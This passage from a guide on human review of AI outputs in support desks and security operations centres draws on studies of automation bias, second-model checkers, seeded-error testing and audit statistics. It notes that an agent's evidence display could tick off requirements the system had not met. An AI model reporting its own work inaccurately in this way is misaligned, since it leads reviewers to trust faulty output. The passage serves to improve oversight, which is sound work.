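This can make review faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display for software that answers questions by browsing the web. It listed each requirement of the task, marked whether the system had met it, and linked it to the supporting text or screenshot. Twelve people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and an ordinary log for the other four:

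| | Ordinary log | Requirements linked to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when they spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

All of these differences are uncertain because the test had only 12 participants. The rise in confidence is still a concern, and the design may have caused it. The marks came from the system's own reasoning, so a green tick could appear beside a requirement the system had not met. In an earlier test by the same researchers, people often defended a wrong approval by saying the system's process looked reasonable. The security practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about persuasive explanations.

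Participants also wanted to know what the system had looked for and not found. An alert report should therefore list the searches that returned nothing, since models often treat an empty result as a sign of safety. Some designs instead show analysts less. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the model's reasoning to the three to five points that most influenced its verdict. An analyst can read these quickly, but they may omit evidence that the model wrongly ignored. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how such displays change analysts' decisions.

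### Judging before seeing the verdict

Researchers have long tried to reduce over-reliance by making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work in which this kind of forced deliberation succeeded. Bono's trial compared analysts who saw an AI verdict with analysts who saw none, but it did not directly test forced deliberation.

Microsoft's system had classified all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so he had to create its mistakes. He reversed some verdicts and attached plausible explanations. Each analyst received 25 emails, including one malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The 56 analysts who saw the verdicts also read that about 95% of "harmless" verdicts were correct. The 52 in the control group saw the emails without any AI output:

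| Email and AI verdict | Analysts' response | With the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly labelled harmless | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly labelled | Cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, correctly labelled | Recognised the attack | 88% | 82% |

Only the differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. A wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. The verdicts also reduced false alarms. On the 19 correctly labelled harmless emails, each analyst raised about three false alarms with the verdicts, compared with nearly seven without. The order of the emails may explain part of the difference in the first row. Analysts with verdicts saw the suspected attacks first, so the mislabelled attack always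 came later, among harmless emails.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts should not review "harmless" verdicts because they mostly agree with those verdicts. The same figures also support the alternative of having analysts judge some of those emails with the verdict hidden. That would take more time and produce more false alarms, so a SOC might do it only for a random sample and for its most important machines.

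Support agents can note the deadline and the refund amount before opening the AI's draft. Recording a first answer also makes it possible to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the usual measure, which counts the cases where someone judged correctly at first, then changed their mind because of wrong AI output.

Showing people the output only when the model is unsure doesn't solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions that the researchers had selected because the model's confidence was low. Seeing the model's suggestions made people more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong.

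### Rejection, targets and pay

Many review screens let a person approve with one click but require typing to reject. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by letting half the workers just mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right value. The second group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Extra work therefore makes people reject less, whether or not the output is faulty, which is a problem where missing a fault is worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

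A support agent should be able to reject a draft with one click and rewrite it afterwards or pass it to a colleague. If the company wants reasons, it can follow *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends that reviewers document why they agree as well as why they disagree. If they had to do this on every ticket, reviewers would soon copy the same phrases, so it fits large refunds and alerts on important servers better than routine work.

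Bonuses for accuracy have a weak record. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers £0.75 on top of £1.95 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and found no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. In Bono's study, analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, but nearly half of those who gave a verdict still missed the mislabelled attack.

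Reviewers with a stake in the work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. But experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

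The case against volume targets rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. In the earlier example, an agent needed 144 seconds per reply, including 90 to read and check the draft, which allows 25 replies an hour. A target of 40 an hour leaves only 90 seconds per reply, so agents can meet it only by checking less, regardless of their training.

### A second model as checker

A second model can read every draft at little cost. It suits checks that compare one text with another, such as whether the refund in a draft matches the order. It can also apply a checklist. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) describes one built from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 security practitioners, which an LLM then used to grade alert reports. The criteria include a clear conclusion, accurate facts and concrete next steps in order of priority. But a clear, well-organised report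 can still be wrong about whether an attack took place.

LLMs can miss most of the errors in a document they review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 scientific conference submissions, made sure that a reader could detect each one, and asked two LLMs for reviews. With ordinary instructions, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When told to cross-check the manuscript's claims, they found 22.2%.

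The models had different strengths. When a number in the introduction contradicted the results, Pixtral-Large detected the error 36% of the time from the text alone, and Qwen2.5-VL did so 1% of the time. But under ordinary instructions, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Both are older open-weight models, and today's best would probably find more. The percentages are therefore less useful than the finding that two models from different developers can miss the same kind of error.

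Shared errors limit what a second model adds. If agents catch 70% of faults and the model catches 50%, together they catch

> 1 − (0.30 × 0.50) = 85%

provided that the model is just as likely to find the faults that agents miss. If it finds only faults that agents would have caught anyway, the total stays at 70%. The same happens if both models read the same outdated help article, since the second will confirm the first one's mistake. The checker should get the current policy and the account record directly, not the material that the first model retrieved.

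The second model should not see the first model's verdict either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with earlier scores. However, the second model in the AIDA triage system saw the first one's verdict, and the system still missed few attacks.

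A team has to test an AI judge as it would test a human one. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, recommends using different model families for the writer and the judge, and having people verify a sample of the judge's decisions. It also recommends reporting sensitivity (the share of faulty items the judge catches) and specificity (the share of sound items it passes) instead of one overall score. Newer models also need this testing. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving websites far more generously than human judges did, with a false positive rate of 43%. GPT-5.5 agreed with people more closely.

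Reviewing only what the checker flags is risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-aid payments. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which also covered unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

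A team can't borrow its catch rate from a published study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Seeded errors measure the rate directly. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing judgement in science, and a support team could adapt it as follows:

1. Copy a finished ticket and replace the customer with an invented one.
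2. Have two experienced agents agree on the correct reply, and keep it as a reference.
3. Introduce one fault into a copy of the reply, and record its type and severity.
4. Place the ticket in an agent's queue, where it looks like any other.
5. Count a catch only if the agent corrects that fault or stops the reply.

A seeded fault must not be able to reach a customer even if the agent approves it. The invented customer's address should belong to the company, the test account should be unable to issue refunds, and the sending software should hold every reply to a test ticket. If one safeguard fails, the others still prevent harm. In a SOC, the seeded alert should concern a machine set aside for tests, and the response tools should not be permitted to isolate or lock anything because of it. Someone outside the shift has to know about the test so they can stop an analyst from calling in an incident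 team.

AESIA's stricter guide suggests a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose, but only in a test environment, because it could cause a real error in live use. However, people who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual. A company can compromise by telling staff that seeded tickets exist without saying which they are.

Step 5 matters because people can notice a fault and do nothing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) but rarely changed their own ratings. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. A team should count these false alarms too, because an agent who rejected every draft would catch every error.

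#### A worked example

A team seeds 40 faults and its agents catch 28, a catch rate of 70%. With so few faults, luck has a large effect on the result. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.70, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 55% to 82%. With 140 catches out of 200, it would narrow to 63–76%. The calculation treats the 40 results as independent, so if a few agents reviewed most of the faults, the true uncertainty is greater.

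The overall catch rate can also hide a weakness in catching one type of fault. Suppose agents caught 18 of 20 seeded false statements (90%) and 10 of 20 seeded omissions (50%), for an overall rate of 70%. If four in five real faults are omissions, the catch rate on real work would be closer to 58%. The team should therefore seed faults that resemble the real ones in type and severity, or weight the results to reflect the real mix.

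Seeded faults should also be rare. A team that handles 1,200 drafts a day could spread 40 seeded faults over 20 working days, or two a day. If 60 real drafts a day are faulty, two more hardly change how often agents see a fault. Ten seeded faults an hour would keep agents more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate would be higher than their ordinary one.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to look for errors. If agents catch 70% of errors with neutral instructions and 90% when asked to look for them, they can find the errors but usually don't look hard enough. If the request makes no difference, they probably lack the knowledge or records they need to find the errors they miss.

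### Auditing closed alerts and simulating attacks

Audits work less well for closed alerts, because missed attacks are so rare. A SOC whose system closes 2,700 alerts a day might recheck a random 300 and find no missed attack. That sounds reassuring, but if 1% of all closed alerts were missed attacks, the chance of drawing 300 without one would still be

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The audit can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or 27 missed attacks a day. When a sample contains no misses, a common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the sample size. The result assumes that auditors recognise every missed attack. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 54 a day.

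To show that the system misses fewer than one attack a day, the SOC would have to recheck about 8,100 closed alerts without finding a missed attack. At five minutes each, that would take 675 hours. In the earlier example, where one closed alert in 12,845 was a missed attack, the SOC would have to recheck about 38,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Simulated attacks fill this gap by giving reviewers more attacks to measure. Testers imitate an intruder on machines set aside for testing and record whether the detector raised an alert, whether the model closed it, and whether an analyst reversed the closure. If the model closes none of 60 simulated attacks, the same shortcut puts its miss rate below about 5%. With three real attacks a day, that is at most 0.15 missed attacks a day, or about one a week, which is a far tighter limit than 300 rechecks provide.

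This limit holds only if real attacks resemble the simulated ones, and Canale's system found far fewer attacks of types it had not been tuned on. Testers should therefore keep some types of attack secret from whoever tunes the system. Random audits are still worthwhile because they can reveal a kind of failure that no tester thought to simulate.

The SOC may learn little about its analysts from simulated attacks if the model rarely makes mistakes. It then has to attach a wrong "harmless" verdict to a simulated attack, as Bono did. It can show the same attack to other analysts without a verdict, to find out how many would have missed it anyway.

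### Signs that approval has become a formality

Software records approvals, edits and times automatically, so managers tend to watch these figures. Each has an innocent explanation:

| Figure | Innocent explanation | What suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Agents approve 99% of drafts | The drafts are good | Agents also approve most seeded faults |
| Agents edit half the drafts | They correct mistakes | They change greetings and leave false statements |
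| Reviews take eight seconds | The replies are short and simple | Long replies and complex refunds take eight seconds too, and agents open no records |
| Analysts never overturn a "harmless" verdict | The system is accurate | Analysts often disagree when the verdict is hidden |

The approval rate is the least informative measure. If 1% of drafts are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who reads nothing approves 100%. The rate is more useful when draft quality suddenly changes. If a help article was wrong for a week and the approval rate for drafts based on it did not fall, agents were probably not checking those drafts.

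Disagreement between the reviewer and the AI is also ambiguous evidence of whether review works. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations center. On seven tickets, the assistant labeled the activity malicious and the analyst closed the case as harmless, but only one of the seven was clearly an error by the assistant. A manager who counted all seven as errors caught would overestimate how well the review works.

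Long reviews aren't necessarily careful ones. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds both on figures they judged correctly and on figures they got wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing software that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but not in a way that would have exposed the hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

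### When the catch rate is too low

Before seeing the test result, a team should decide how many escaped errors it can accept. Suppose the support team with 1,200 drafts a day, 5% of them faulty, can accept six escaped errors a day. It then needs a catch rate of 90%, because at 70%, 18 get through. The upper end of its interval was 82%, so it has almost certainly failed. Passing is harder to prove, because with 40 seeded faults, agents would have to catch all 40 for the lower end of the interval to rise above 90%.

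Since escaped errors depend on the number of outputs, the error rate and the catch rate, the team can change any of the three:

- **Reduce the volume.** If the system drafted replies for only 400 tickets a day, six errors would escape at the present catch rate. Agents would write the other 800 themselves, with mistakes of their own.
- **Narrow the model's task.** The team could stop drafts on the topics with the most faults, or have the model find the relevant policy clauses and leave the answer to the agent.
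- **Add time.** On the search curve that Lijo uses, going from 70% to 90% takes about 1.9 times as long. This helps agents who find faults when warned, but not agents who don't know the rule.
- **Withdraw the system.** This is the right choice if the other changes fail, or if agents keep approving faults that the company can't accept at all, such as another customer's data.

Narrowing the task is often the best first step in a SOC. Canale tested different ways of responding to 73 simulated attack cases. When a simulated person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes and with 76 reviews a day. When the model could close alerts and isolate machines by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. Two of the model's 16 automatic actions a day were taken against harmless activity. Canale concludes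 that automatic response suits a small set of actions where the model is very confident and a mistake does little damage.

After any change, the team has to repeat the test with new seeded faults, because agents may remember the old ones. Before withdrawing the system, the team should test how staff perform without it. Bono's control group, working without the AI, missed 17% of the mislabelled attacks and raised false alarms on about a third of the harmless emails, so removing the AI would not have eliminated errors. If the team does withdraw the system, it can keep generating drafts that agents never see or send, to check whether a later version makes fewer mistakes.
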